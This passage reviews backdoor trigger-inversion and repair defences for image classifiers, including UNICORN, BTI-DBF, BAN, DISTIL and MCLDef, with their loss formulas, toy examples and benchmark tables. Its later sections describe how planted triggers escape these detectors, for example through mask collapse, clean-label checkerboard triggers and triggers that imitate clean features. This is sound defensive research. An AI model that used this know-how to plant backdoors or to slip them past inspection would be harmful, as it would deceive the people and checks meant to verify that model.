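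The transformation could help when the trigger is a wave pattern, for example. Such a trigger changes nearly every pixel, but it alters only a few numbers in the image's Fourier transform, which describes the image as a sum of waves. A preference for small masks then becomes useful again, even though the trigger covers the whole image.

The defender doesn't know which transformation the attacker's trigger requires, so UNICORN learns one. It trains two networks, P in place of φ and Q in place of φ⁻¹. Both are U-Nets, which take an image and output another of the same size. The search requires Q(P(x)) to reproduce x to within 0.01 and limits the mask to 10% of the transformed space.

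A stealth constraint also requires the structural similarity (SSIM) between the clean and triggered images to exceed 0.85. Without this limit, the recovered triggers destroyed much of the image. However, the limit can also rule out the true trigger. It would exclude Jindal and colleagues' noise overlay, for example, which has an SSIM of only 0.51.

Since P can be almost any function, the size of a mask in its output is hard to interpret. A 3 by 3 patch covers less than 1% of a CIFAR-10 image, but when Wang, Mei and colleagues limited the mask to 1%, the activations produced by the recovered trigger had a cosine similarity of only 0.46 to those produced by the real one. With a 10% limit, the similarity was 0.88. They also warn that searching over transformations alone tends to find general ones with no specific connection to the planted backdoor, a problem the disentanglement loss is meant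 to address.

### The disentanglement loss

UNICORN splits the model at the last convolutional layer into h, the part before the cut, and g, the part after it. It divides the activations at the cut into trigger features, which it calls compromised, and clean features, which it calls benign. In the formal definition, the compromised part lies along the direction in which adding the true trigger changes the activations most. Because the true trigger is unknown during the search, UNICORN learns a second mask, n, that covers at most 10% of the activations.

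Let F(x) be the image x with the candidate trigger, and let v be a different clean image. Then

A_c = n·h(F(x))

A_b = (1 − n)·h(v)

L_dis = cross-entropy(y, g(A_c, A_b)) + |n|

Suppose the candidate target class is "cat". UNICORN adds the candidate trigger to a picture of a truck and keeps up to 10% of the resulting activations. It takes the rest from a clean picture of a horse and passes the combination through g, which has to output "cat". A candidate that slightly changes thousands of activations will probably fail, because the combination discards most of the changes. A candidate that strongly changes a few activations can succeed. UNICORN treats the constraint as satisfied when the cross-entropy is below 0.5, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 61% for the target class.

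Wang, Mei and colleagues checked the underlying assumption on a network with a known patch trigger. They kept the compromised part of the activations and replaced the benign part with activations from 100 random clean images, and the network still predicted the target class 95.32% of the time. This is good evidence that the assumption holds for the patch trigger, but they didn't report the same check for a global trigger.

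The loss resembles a contrastive loss in that it uses two images to isolate the trigger's effect, which should stay constant, from content that varies. But it is a cross-entropy on a class label. It doesn't measure the similarity of two representations, and it has no negative pairs.

Because L_dis doesn't push the selected activations away from clean features, it is low whenever those activations override the rest, whether or not they are trigger features. Very strong natural cat features in the selected 10% might also override a horse's features, and the loss would then be low even in a model with no backdoor. A contrastive term could treat clean cat images as negatives and push the recovered trigger's activations away from theirs.

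The full search minimises

cross-entropy(y, f(F(x))) + w₁·‖Q(P(x)) − x‖ + w₂·|m| − w₃·SSIM(F(x), x) + w₄·L_dis

where f is the whole model. Gradient descent adjusts P, Q, both masks and the pattern t together. Each weight is zero while its constraint holds and jumps to a fixed value when the search violates it, so a trigger gains nothing by becoming smaller or fainter than the limits demand. UNICORN repeats the search for every class and flags the model if any recovered trigger has an ASR above 90%. It needs about ten clean images per class and takes 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse.

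A variant for encoders is closer to contrastive learning. An encoder doesn't output classes, so the search instead maximises the similarity between the representations of a triggered image and a reference image from the target class. Like a contrastive loss, this pulls representations together, but it has no term that pushes others apart. Wang, Mei and colleagues tested it on BadEncoder, an attack that plants a patch backdoor in a SimCLR encoder. In classifiers built on the encoder, the recovered triggers had an average ASR of 97.01%, against 97.87% for the real ones. The test favoured the method because the reference images came from the classes the attacker had chosen.

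### What the constraint adds

For the main ablation, Wang, Mei and colleagues trained EfficientNetB0 networks on CIFAR-10 with eight kinds of trigger and ran UNICORN with and without the disentanglement constraint. The recovered triggers had an average ASR of 94.25% with the constraint and 64.56% without it. (The individual results without it average 65.0%, a discrepancy too small to matter.) The table gives these results, along with a comparison with Neural Cleanse on ResNet18. All figures are the recovered trigger's ASR, in percent, on test images that the search hadn't used.

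| Trigger | Neural Cleanse, ResNet18 | UNICORN, ResNet18 | UNICORN without the constraint, EfficientNetB0 | UNICORN with the constraint, EfficientNetB0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92.40 | 99.61 | 68.08 | 98.95 |
| Overlay | 90.75 | 99.74 | 64.64 | 97.89 |
| Wave | 89.69 | 99.17 | 68.78 | 95.99 |
| 1977 photo filter | 63.63 | 96.54 | 63.20 | 92.42 |
| Kelvin photo filter | 67.46 | 94.57 | 55.42 | 95.54 |
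| Moon photo filter | 73.93 | 97.50 | 70.50 | 91.41 |
| Warp | 61.90 | 99.95 | 58.82 | 85.93 |
| Reduced colour depth | 55.83 | 99.33 | 70.54 | 95.89 |

The constraint adds 31 points for the patch and an average of 29 for the seven global triggers, so separating the activations helps about equally with both kinds. UNICORN's advantage over Neural Cleanse is much larger for filters, warps and colour depth than for the others, probably because of the learned transformation.

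Neither the transformation nor the disentanglement constraint achieves much by itself. When Wang, Mei and colleagues added the constraint to Neural Cleanse, the ASR for the 1977 filter rose only from 63.63% to 70.35%. UNICORN with the transformation but without the constraint reached 63.20% on the same filter. With both, it reached 92% to 97%. These tests used different networks, so the comparison is rough.

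Adding the constraint probably raises the ASR by reducing overfitting. A constraint narrows the choice of triggers, so it can't improve the best possible result on the images used in the search. But two U-Nets are easily flexible enough to find an alteration that works on 100 clean images and fails on new ones. Swapping in the activations of other images forces the trigger to work with many more combinations of content. If so, some of the 30-point gain comes from better generalisation and would appear even if the search hadn't come any closer to the attacker's trigger.

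A less prominent experiment bears more directly on reconstruction, comparing the activations produced by recovered and real triggers while varying how strictly the search enforces disentanglement. When the permitted cross-entropy rose from 0.5 to 10, which nearly removes the constraint, the cosine similarity fell from 0.88 to 0.56 for the patch, from 0.80 to 0.55 for the warp, from 0.72 to 0.47 for the 1977 filter, and from 0.69 to 0.43 for reduced colour depth. The constraint therefore brings the recovered trigger closer to the real one in latent space. It is harder to judge how close they are, because the study gives no score for an unrelated pattern that also causes inputs to be classified as the target class.

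The recovered triggers had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 95.60% across nine architectures and two datasets. ASR ranged from 84.45% to 100% for warps and from 91.41% to 99.64% for filters. In a separate detection test with 20 clean and 20 backdoored models per attack, UNICORN classified 95% of the models correctly for patches, 97.5% for the 1977 filter and 92.5% for warps. Neural Cleanse classified 95%, 52.5% and 67.5% correctly for the same three attacks.

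### Working triggers and true triggers

A high ASR doesn't mean that a recovered trigger resembles the attacker's, because the search optimises ASR. For one patch attack, UNICORN returned a patch of the right colour in the right corner. But Wang, Mei and colleagues acknowledge that a trigger can activate a backdoor without being identical to the planted one, and they found that recovered triggers differed more from the planted ones for filters, warps and colour depth than for pixel patterns. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* also argues that quite different triggers can activate the same backdoor.

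Inversion can find a working pattern in a model that has no backdoor. Tao and colleagues ran their inversion method on a normally trained ImageNet model and found a pattern of 822 pixels, under 2% of the image, that made the model classify 70% of images as the chosen class.

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, measured the resemblance in latent space while testing BTI-DBF, their own method, which isolates the clean features first. In the warp attack, UNICORN identified the right target class in 86% of trials and Neural Cleanse in only 16%. Yet the images UNICORN produced were slightly further from the real triggered images, at a distance of 0.50 against 0.41. For the patch, both methods always found the target class, and UNICORN's distance was more than twice as large, at 18.34 against 8.20. UNICORN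 did come closer for the overlay, at 2.19 against 6.49. (The scale of these distances differs from one attack to another.)

In the same tests, UNICORN identified the correct target class in only 34% of trials for reduced colour depth, although its recovered triggers had reached an ASR of 99% in the original study. Both results can hold if the search also finds effective patterns for classes that the attacker never chose.

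IARPA's backdoor programme funded FeatureRE and UNICORN, and its *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) calls UNICORN "a robust solution", citing the 95.60% figure. An independent comparison in *BAN* (2024), which introduces a rival detector, was less favourable. Xu, Liu and colleagues found that UNICORN's default settings were too powerful for their models, because it recovered a working trigger from every one, including the clean ones. They therefore adjusted its thresholds. They also relaxed FeatureRE's constraints, because its defaults failed even on patches. The table shows how many of the 60 models in each row each method flagged after these changes.

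| Models | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Patch | 56 | 46 | 49 |
| Noise overlay | 59 | 48 | 55 |
| Warp | 34 | 47 | 55 |
| Input-aware | 0 | 37 | 44 |
| Reduced colour depth | 9 | 33 | 40 |

UNICORN was the best of the three on warps, input-aware triggers and colour depth, but it flagged a third of the clean models. This could happen if strong natural features can satisfy the disentanglement loss, though badly tuned thresholds could also cause it. Neural Cleanse did better on patches and overlays and raised no false alarms.

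FeatureRE's repair was similarly uneven. In Xu, Liu and colleagues' tests, flipping the selected activations lowered the ASR to 0.03% for a warp and to zero for an input-aware trigger, but left it at 39.28% for an overlay, 98.13% for reduced colour depth and 99.79% for a patch. Xu, Huang and colleagues found similar results on CIFAR-10, where the ASR after repair was still 35.42% for the patch and 100% for colour depth. The original 0.26% average covered filters, warps and input-aware triggers, but no ordinary patches or overlays.

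Xu, Liu and colleagues attribute the difficulty with patches to weak trigger features. When they split the activations of their own networks into clean and trigger features, the warp's trigger features pushed the final layer toward the wrong output far more strongly than the patch's did. A method that searches for a few dominant activations can therefore find the warp more easily, even though it alters the whole image and the patch changes only nine pixels.

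## BTI-DBF: finding the clean features first

FeatureRE and UNICORN search directly for the activations that belong to the trigger, although the defender has no triggered images to learn from. Xu, Huang and colleagues say this is why the recovered triggers match the real ones poorly. When the search starts from the trigger, the defender has to try every class as the target and assume how the trigger acts, for instance through a mask and a pattern. If that assumption is wrong, the search recovers the wrong trigger.

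BTI-DBF (backdoor trigger inversion via decoupling benign features) uses the defender's correctly labeled clean images to find the clean features first, then treats the remaining features as trigger features. It needs full access to the model and a set of clean images, by default 5% of the size of the training set (2,500 images for CIFAR-10).

### The feature mask

As with UNICORN, let h be the part of the model up to the last convolutional layer and g the part after it. The first step learns a mask m with an entry between 0 and 1 for every activation, by minimising

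cross-entropy(y, g(m·h(x))) − cross-entropy(y, g((1 − m)·h(x)))

over the clean images x and their true labels y. The first term is small when the kept activations are enough to classify the image correctly. The second term has a minus sign, so the total also falls when the remaining activations give a wrong answer. The formula contains no target class and sets no limit on the mask, whereas UNICORN allows its mask to cover at most 10% of the activations.

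A toy network with two classes, "truck" and "cat", and only four activations shows how clean images can expose a trigger feature. Suppose the score for "truck" minus the score for "cat" is

a₁ + a₂ + a₃ − 5a₄

The first three activations are evidence for a truck, and the fourth is the trigger feature for the target class "cat". On a clean truck image the activations are (2, 1, 1, 0.5), because the trigger feature is slightly active even without the trigger. With the mask (1, 1, 1, 0), the kept activations give "truck" a lead of 4 and a cross-entropy of 0.02. The remaining activation gives "cat" a lead of 2.5 and a cross-entropy of 2.58, so the total is 0.02 − 2.58 = −2.56. With the mask (1, 1, 1, 1), the total is 0.20 − 0.69 = −0.49. The search minimizes this total, so it favors the mask that leaves out the trigger feature, even though it uses no images containing the trigger.

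### The generator

The second step keeps the mask fixed and trains a U-Net, G, to alter images. It minimises

‖m·(h(x) − h(G(x)))‖ − ‖(1 − m)·(h(x) − h(G(x)))‖

while the distance between x and G(x) stays below a limit τ, set to 0.3. If an altered image exceeds the limit, training only reduces that distance until the image is back within it. In the toy network, a trigger that raises the fourth activation from 0.5 to 2.5 and leaves the others alone has a loss of −2. An alteration that damages the truck features increases the first term.

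Because the formula doesn't include the target class, one search is enough for all classes. The defender then runs the altered images through the model and takes the most frequent prediction as the target class. The search takes about 60 seconds on a single graphics card for CIFAR-10, which is more than 20 times faster than UNICORN and three times faster than Tao and colleagues' method. The time saved grows with the number of classes. Xu, Liu and colleagues estimate that FeatureRE would need more than 400 hours for a 200-class ImageNet model, because it takes over two hours per class.

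Like a contrastive loss, the generator's loss pulls positive pairs together and pushes negative pairs apart. The original image and its altered version form a positive pair on the kept activations and a negative pair on the remaining ones. UNICORN's disentanglement loss does not push pairs apart.

BTI-DBF still differs from InfoNCE. In InfoNCE, a pair is positive or negative across the whole feature vector, while BTI-DBF treats an image and its altered version as a positive pair on the clean features and a negative pair on the rest. InfoNCE also compares the true partner with the other images in the batch. BTI-DBF compares each image only with its own altered version, so it has no batch of negatives and no temperature. A negative that is already far away hardly affects InfoNCE, but in BTI-DBF every further unit of distance lowers the loss by the same amount, so the limit on how much the image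 can change has to stop the push. InfoNCE normally trains the encoder, while BTI-DBF leaves the model fixed and changes the images, so it can only use a separation that already exists in the network.

### How well the triggers match

Xu, Huang and colleagues also included BTI-DBF in their latent-space comparison of recovered and real triggers on CIFAR-10. For each attack, they trained ten models with different target classes and ran the search five times on each. The table also shows results without the mask, where the generator could change all activations. Distances are comparable only within a row.

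| Trigger | Distance, best earlier method | Distance, BTI-DBF | Distance, no mask | Target class found, BTI-DBF | Target class found, no mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 patch | 8.20 | 7.81 | 8.33 | 100% | 68% |
| 10% noise overlay | 2.19 | 1.79 | 1.53 | 100% | 42% |
| Warp | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 100% | 24% |
| Input-aware | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 100% | 22% |
| Reduced colour depth | 11.75 | 6.38 | 10.34 | 98% | 44% |

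For the patch, the trigger BTI-DBF recovers is only slightly closer to the real one than Neural Cleanse's, but for the warp and the reduced colour depth it roughly halves the distance of the best earlier method. The mask raises the rate of finding the target class by 32 points for the patch and by 54 to 76 points for the global triggers (overlay, warp and colour depth). Without a mask, the generator can satisfy the loss with any change that disturbs the network, and most such changes are unrelated to the backdoor.

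But a small distance doesn't prove that a method has found the right trigger. For the overlay, the version without a mask came closer to the real triggered images, yet it found the target class in fewer than half the trials. BTI-DBF also didn't always have the smallest distance. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Tao and colleagues' method came closer than BTI-DBF for the patch (0.07 against 0.24) and the overlay (0.15 against 0.33). BTI-DBF was still the closest for the warp and found its target class every time, while no other method did so in more than 34% of trials.

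The choice of layer affects BTI-DBF's results much more for the warp than for the patch or the overlay. At the eleventh convolutional layer, BTI-DBF found the target class in 94% of patch trials and all overlay trials, but in only 20% of warp trials. For the warp, this rose to 62% at the thirteenth layer and 100% at the fifteenth. The overlay also covers the whole image, so coverage alone doesn't explain the difference.

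### Removing the backdoor

The removal method fine-tunes the model on clean images and their altered versions, both with the true label. An extra loss term, ‖h(x) − h(G(x))‖, pulls the two representations together across all activations. This is merging as the first section defines it, because the repair treats the two images as an entirely positive pair, whereas the search treated them as a partly negative one.

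The method then learns a new mask and generator on the repaired model, and goes through the cycle five times because the first recovered trigger is often not good enough. After one round, the ASR was 21.5% for the patch, 31.8% for the overlay and 10.5% for the warp. After five rounds, it was 1.4%, 7.9% and 0.9%, with clean accuracy between 90.8% and 92.0%. Repeating the procedure without the mask left the ASR at 35.1%, 18.6% and 28.4%, so the mask contributes here as well.

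A second defence, purification, leaves the model unchanged. It trains another network to undo the generator's changes and passes every input through that network before it reaches the model. Purification can also flag triggered inputs, since the model's prediction should change once the trigger is gone. On CIFAR-10, that test caught 99% of inputs with the patch and 97% of those with the warp.

Later tests confirm the results for patch triggers better than those for overlay triggers. Xu, Liu and colleagues tested the removal method, and *REFINE* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested purification. The *REFINE* team shares several members with the BTI-DBF team. The table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10 after each defence, in percent.

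| Trigger | Removal, original study | Removal, Xu, Liu and colleagues | Purification, original study | Purification, Chen, Shao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 1.36 | 13.12 | 1.23 | 5.60 |
| Overlay | 7.92 | 100.00 | 1.00 | 61.52 |
| Warp | 0.94 | 4.89 | 1.60 | 4.37 |

In the recovered images shown by Chen, Shao and colleagues, BTI-DBF reproduced the patch well but returned a pattern quite unlike the real overlay. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, purification reduced the patch's ASR to 6.2% but left the overlay's at 97.7% and the warp's at 92.2%. The original study had reported 1.4% for the overlay and 0.1% for the warp on its own ImageNet subset.

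The low figures for the warp on CIFAR-10 are weaker evidence for BTI-DBF than they look. When Xu, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their models on clean images alone, without a recovered trigger, the warp's ASR fell to 1.1%, lower than with BTI-DBF. The recovered trigger clearly helped against the patch, whose ASR was still 87.8% after the same fine-tuning.

### A mask full of ones

In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues trace the failures to the first step, where nothing in the formula limits the mask. If every mask entry becomes 1, the mask keeps all the activations, so they classify clean images well. The remaining activations are all zero and can't classify anything, which also fits the formula's objective.

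This happens in the toy network if the trigger feature has zero activation on clean truck images, so that the activations are (2, 1, 1, 0). The correct mask (1, 1, 1, 0) and the full mask (1, 1, 1, 1) then both keep a lead of 4 for "truck" and leave only zeros behind. Each has a total of 0.02 − 0.69 = −0.67, so the formula can't distinguish them, and the result would depend on the mask's starting values. The published algorithm starts every entry at 0, so the trigger feature's entry would stay at 0, which is correct.

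But a trigger feature is rarely so isolated. If clean cat images have the activations (0, 0, 0, 0.2), the trigger feature also serves as a cat feature, which is a simple case of entanglement with the target class. Keeping the feature gives these images a total of 0.31 − 0.69 = −0.38, while removing it gives +0.38. Because of the cat images, the optimization now favors a mask of all ones.

In the second step, a full mask makes (1 − m) zero, which removes the push from the generator's loss and leaves only the pull. The real trigger, which changes the fourth activation from 0 to 2, then has a loss of +2. Leaving the image unchanged has a loss of 0, the lowest possible. The generator therefore learns to leave images unchanged, and a backdoored model appears clean.

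The mask covers 8,192 activations in the networks that Xu, Liu and colleagues used. They optimised the mask with and without a penalty on its size, and measured how well the remaining activations classify clean images.

| Trigger | Activations kept, no penalty | Cross-entropy of the rest, no penalty | Activations kept, with penalty | Cross-entropy of the rest, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
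| Patch | 98% | 2.17 | 28% | 0.26 |
| Noise overlay | 99% | 2.22 | 25% | 0.20 |
| Warp | 94% | 2.39 | 90% | 2.34 |
| Input-aware | 96% | 2.25 | 96% | 2.25 |
| Reduced colour depth | 89% | 2.78 | 87% | 2.80 |

An even guess among ten classes has a cross-entropy of 2.30, about what a network would produce from a vector of zeros. Without the penalty, the patch and the overlay have almost nothing left outside the mask, and the cross-entropy is close to 2.30. For reduced colour depth it is well above 2.30, so the remaining activations push clean images towards wrong classes. Such a strong trigger feature can keep the mask from filling up, as in the first version of the toy example.

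As with FeatureRE, the strength of a trigger's features matters more here than how much of the image the trigger covers. The warp's features may be so strong because a trigger that barely alters the pixels needs more influential features to succeed, according to *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

Mask collapse could also explain why BTI-DBF failed against a recent clean-label attack. *Checkerboard* (2026) introduces the attack, which makes alternate pixels slightly lighter and darker across the whole image. On CIFAR-10, it changes each pixel by at most 10/255 and needs only 20 poisoned samples. BTI-DBF returned images that looked identical to clean ones, and the model spread its predictions for them almost evenly over the classes. The study suggests that the trigger overlaps with clean content everywhere, so BTI-DBF can't isolate it.

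Coverage can't be the whole explanation, because Xu, Huang and colleagues had reduced the ASR of a backdoor with a global chessboard trigger to 0%. A balanced set of unchanged images would also produce an even spread of predictions, so the generator may have learned to leave images unchanged, though *Checkerboard* doesn't report the mask.

An attacker could also target the first step. Xu, Huang and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning a patch-backdoored model until its trigger features could classify clean images too, but their removal method still lowered the ASR to 0.8%. According to *A4O* (2025), BTI-DBF is less effective against COMBAT, an attack that trains a trigger generator to imitate clean features.

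### BAN's penalty and neuron noise

The proposed correction adds the term λ·|m| to the mask formula, where |m| is the size of the mask. In the toy example with the silent trigger feature, λ = 0.1 breaks the tie. The correct mask totals −0.67 + 0.3 = −0.37, against −0.27 for the full mask.

A penalty that is too strong causes the opposite problem. With λ = 0.4, the correct mask totals 0.53, while (1, 0, 0, 0) totals 0.40 and becomes the best choice. Two of the three truck features are then treated as trigger features.

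Real networks can switch abruptly between the two failures. In one example on CIFAR-10, Xu, Liu and colleagues found a mask size of 7,898 at λ = 0.7, 597 at 0.8 and 22 at 0.9. At 0.8, the supposed trigger features classified clean images much better than the supposed clean features did, with a cross-entropy of 0.23 against 0.99. They chose λ = 0.75. Even at that value, the activations left outside the mask for the patch and the overlay have a cross-entropy of only 0.26 and 0.20, so they must include many clean features. The penalty keeps the mask from filling up, but it doesn't fully separate clean features from trigger features.

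It nevertheless makes BTI-DBF a much better detector, probably because the generator can again change a large group of activations, and in a backdoored model the trigger is an easy way to change them.

BAN searches, without a generator, for small changes to the model's weights and biases that make it misclassify clean images. These changes are called adversarial neuron noise. Each neuron's weights are multiplied by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, and a gradient search chooses δ and ξ to maximize the cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, neither value can exceed 0.3. In a clean model, the resulting errors are spread over many classes. In a backdoored model, the noise also amplifies the neurons that lead to the target class, so the errors are concentrated in that class.

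With noise alone, results varied a lot between runs. BAN therefore also learns the mask, using the penalty, and passes only the activations outside it to the final layer. If the noisy model then assigns most clean images to one class, BAN flags the model. Detection needs only 1% as many clean images as there are images in the training set. The table shows how many models each method flagged on CIFAR-10. The first three columns cover 20 ResNet18 models per row, and the last two cover 60 models with three different architectures.

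| Models | Original BTI-DBF (of 20) | Corrected BTI-DBF (of 20) | BAN (of 20) | Corrected BTI-DBF (of 60) | BAN (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Patch | 5 | 18 | 20 | 53 | 59 |
| Noise overlay | 0 | 20 | 18 | 55 | 55 |
| Warp | 7 | 18 | 20 | 48 | 59 |
| Input-aware | 19 | 20 | 20 | 54 | 59 |
| Reduced colour depth | 20 | 20 | 20 | 50 | 58 |

The correction helped most with the overlay, raising the number of detected models from zero to all 20. But on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, it raised the number of detected warp models only from four to six out of ten, and lowered the number for input-aware triggers from nine to eight. BAN detected all ten in both cases.

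The original method scored zero on overlays in the later study, whereas Xu, Huang and colleagues reported 100%. Part of the gap comes from what each study measured. The original study tested only backdoored models and checked whether the most common prediction was the right class, which doesn't require deciding whether a backdoor exists. The studies also used different training schedules and overlay strengths (10% in the original and 20% in the later one). These differences don't fully explain the gap, but the independent failures on overlays suggest that the original result depends on the particular models.

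BAN also repairs models by fine-tuning them to give correct answers despite the noise. Across the five attacks on ResNet18, this lowered the average ASR to 2.2% and the overlay's to 4.1%. BTI-DBF's removal method left an average of 24.5%. On a Swin transformer, a different type of network, the overlay still had an ASR of 26.2% after BAN's repair and 100% after BTI-DBF's. BAN takes 56 seconds on CIFAR-10, against 77 for BTI-DBF, and is about five times faster on the 200-class ImageNet models. But BAN doesn't reconstruct the trigger, so a defender who wants to see the attacker's pattern still needs a search over images.

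### DISTIL: a search without separated features

The mask and the push keep the search away from arbitrary changes that fool the network. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025) pursues the same aim by restricting which patterns the search can produce. It searches the latent space of a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image by removing a little noise at each step. It doesn't divide the suspect classifier's activations into clean and trigger features.

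For a chosen source class and target class, DISTIL moves each step of the diffusion process in the direction that increases

log [ p(target | xₜ) / p(source | xₜ) ]

where xₜ is the unfinished image at step t and p is the suspect model's probability. It also adds random noise at every step, because an arbitrary fooling pattern tends to stop working after a small disturbance, while a planted trigger should survive. After 50 steps, DISTIL accepts the finished pattern if the model assigns it to the target class with a probability of at least 95%. Otherwise it tries again, up to five times.

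The search needs no clean images, but deciding whether the model is backdoored does. DISTIL adds the pattern to held-out images of the source class and measures how far the model's predictions shift towards the target class. The model's score is the highest average shift over all pairs of classes. A faster version tests only one source class for each target class, the one whose average features are least similar to the target's.

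Mirzaei and colleagues compared DISTIL with BTI-DBF on models from BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored networks. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in percent. The last two columns give results after they fine-tuned each model on correctly labeled images containing the recovered trigger.

| Trigger | Detection accuracy, BTI-DBF | Detection accuracy, DISTIL | ASR after repair, BTI-DBF | ASR after repair, DISTIL |
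|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 84.0 | 94.9 | 8.7 | 8.6 |
| Overlay | 85.7 | 93.4 | 6.5 | 5.3 |
| Warp | 86.8 | 84.4 | 9.2 | 10.5 |
| Input-aware | 79.2 | 93.2 | 10.8 | 7.4 |
| Reduced colour depth | 76.4 | 88.7 | 12.4 | 9.0 |

DISTIL detects more of the backdoors than BTI-DBF, except for the warp, where BTI-DBF is slightly better. This is probably because DISTIL adds one fixed pattern to every image, which can't reproduce a warp, while BTI-DBF's generator can change each image differently. The two methods differ much less in repair than in detection. BTI-DBF also handled the overlay well in these tests, which adds to the evidence that its success depends on the model.

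The diffusion model accounts for much of DISTIL's performance. On round 11 of IARPA's TrojAI benchmark, detection accuracy was 80.4% with it and 57.4% when Mirzaei and colleagues optimised the pixels directly, even though the pixel search also had clean images. Leaving out the added noise lowered accuracy by only 3.5 points. BTI-DBF reached 54.3% on the same round, so restricting the search to patterns that an image generator can produce was more useful there than separating the features. But Mirzaei and colleagues judged only by eye how closely the recovered triggers resembled the real ones, so their results don't establish which method comes closer to the attacker's pattern.

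## MCLDef: using a recovered trigger to merge triggered and clean features

BTI-DBF's repair pulls the features of a triggered image towards those of its clean version. MCLDef, an earlier method, does this with a contrastive loss, which also pushes the triggered image's features away from those the trigger produced before the repair. In *Model-Contrastive Learning for Backdoor Defense*, Yue, Xia and colleagues (2022) reconstructed the trigger with Neural Cleanse, which penalises mask size, and assumed that another method had already identified the target class. MCLDef therefore doesn't improve the reconstruction. But Yue and colleagues also ran their repair with the attacker's real trigger, so we can measure how much a poor reconstruction weakens the repair.

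### A separate cluster for triggered images

Yue and colleagues planted five different backdoors in CIFAR-10 networks and took the feature vectors from just before the final classifier. They plotted these in two dimensions with t-SNE, which places points near each other if their original vectors were close. The clean images formed ten clusters, one per class. The poisoned samples formed another cluster, apart from the clean images of the target class, although the network gives both groups the same label.

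Three of the attacks changed the labels of the poisoned samples. In those plots, the poisoned cluster split into ten smaller ones that matched the ten true classes. The network therefore still represents whether a triggered image shows a truck or a horse, even though it classifies both as "dog", the target class. This helps merging, because the information about the true class can still be recovered. The other two attacks were clean-label. Their poisoned samples all come from the target class, and they formed one dense cluster.

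Huang and colleagues had seen the same kind of clustering while developing DBD. The clusters here are probably tidier than they would often be in practice, because the attacker poisoned 8% or 10% of the data and the networks trained without random cropping or flipping. Distances between t-SNE clusters mean little, so the plots show that the network separates triggered images from clean ones, but not by how much.

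### The pairs and the loss

MCLDef uses two copies of the backdoored model. One stays fixed, and the other, identical at first, undergoes the repair. Write h₀ for the fixed model's feature extractor and h for that of the model under repair. For a clean image x and the same image x' with the recovered trigger, the method computes

z = h(x')

z_clean = h₀(x)

z_trig = h₀(x')

The vectors z and z_clean form the positive pair, and z and z_trig form the negative pair. The loss for one image is

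−log [ exp(sim(z, z_clean)/τ) / (exp(sim(z, z_clean)/τ) + exp(sim(z, z_trig)/τ)) ]

where sim is cosine similarity and the temperature τ is 0.5. This is NT-Xent with one positive and one negative, so MCLDef uses a contrastive loss in the strict sense, which UNICORN and BTI-DBF don't. (An overview passage in the study describes the negative pairs as two different clean images, but the formula contains no such pairs.)

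Suppose the clean and triggered features of a truck image have a similarity of 0.2 in the original model. Before the repair, z equals z_trig, so the two similarities in the loss are 0.2 and 1.0. The exponentials are 1.49 and 7.39, and the loss is −log(1.49/8.88) = 1.78. If training brings the similarities to 0.9 and 0.1, the exponentials are 6.05 and 1.22 and the loss drops to 0.18.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two similarities. A perfect repair, with z exactly equal to z_clean, would have similarities of 1.0 and 0.2 and the same loss of 0.18. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.0 would give a lower loss, 0.15, even though the repair is imperfect. The loss therefore rewards the model for moving its features past the clean ones, as long as this takes them further from the triggered ones.

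This happens because cosine similarity is flat at its maximum. At the start, z coincides with z_trig, so the push away from z_trig has no effect and only the pull toward z_clean moves z. By the time z reaches z_clean, the pull has faded but the push remains.

MCLDef takes the form of its loss from *Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (Li, He and Song, 2021), which presents a method for parties to train a shared model without exchanging their data. Each party pulls its current model's features towards those of the shared model and pushes them away from those of its own previous model. The method adds this loss to an ordinary supervised loss. MCLDef's published objective has no supervised loss, uses no labels, and doesn't train the final layer. It also passes no clean images through the model under repair. The repaired model therefore stays accurate on clean images only if the changes that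 correct its handling of triggered images don't disrupt its handling of clean ones.

Li and colleagues also note that when the positive and negative vectors are identical, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69, whatever the model does. In MCLDef, this happens if the recovered trigger doesn't change the original model's features. Such a trigger provides no training signal, and one that changes the features only slightly provides a weak signal.

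### What the contrastive loss adds

Yue and colleagues gave every defence clean images amounting to 5% of the training set. They tested small networks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and a larger one on 20 classes of ImageNet. The most informative comparison is with Neural Cleanse, which repairs the model by retraining it with the recovered trigger and true labels. Both methods recover the trigger the same way, so the difference in their results should come from the repair. All figures in the table are percentages.

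| Dataset | Trigger | ASR before | ASR, Neural Cleanse | ASR, MCLDef | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy, Neural Cleanse | Clean accuracy, MCLDef |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets patch | 99.64 | 3.58 | 2.22 | 83.01 | 81.37 | 82.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | Trojan patch | 99.38 | 3.86 | 2.62 | 82.84 | 79.61 | 82.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | "Blend" | 98.98 | 3.01 | 2.12 | 84.20 | 80.94 | 83.98 |
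| CIFAR-10 | clean-label patch | 95.47 | 5.71 | 0.24 | 86.44 | 77.31 | 83.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | SIG wave | 99.03 | 17.33 | 3.56 | 84.64 | 73.34 | 73.81 |
| GTSRB | BadNets patch | 100 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 97.86 | 92.31 | 96.32 |
| GTSRB | Trojan patch | 99.38 | 0.54 | 2.77 | 98.08 | 92.37 | 96.41 |
| GTSRB | "Blend" | 99.04 | 1.08 | 0.32 | 97.79 | 91.39 | 96.22 |
| ImageNet subset | BadNets patch | 100 | 0.84 | 1.79 | 79.16 | 72.42 | 79.89 |
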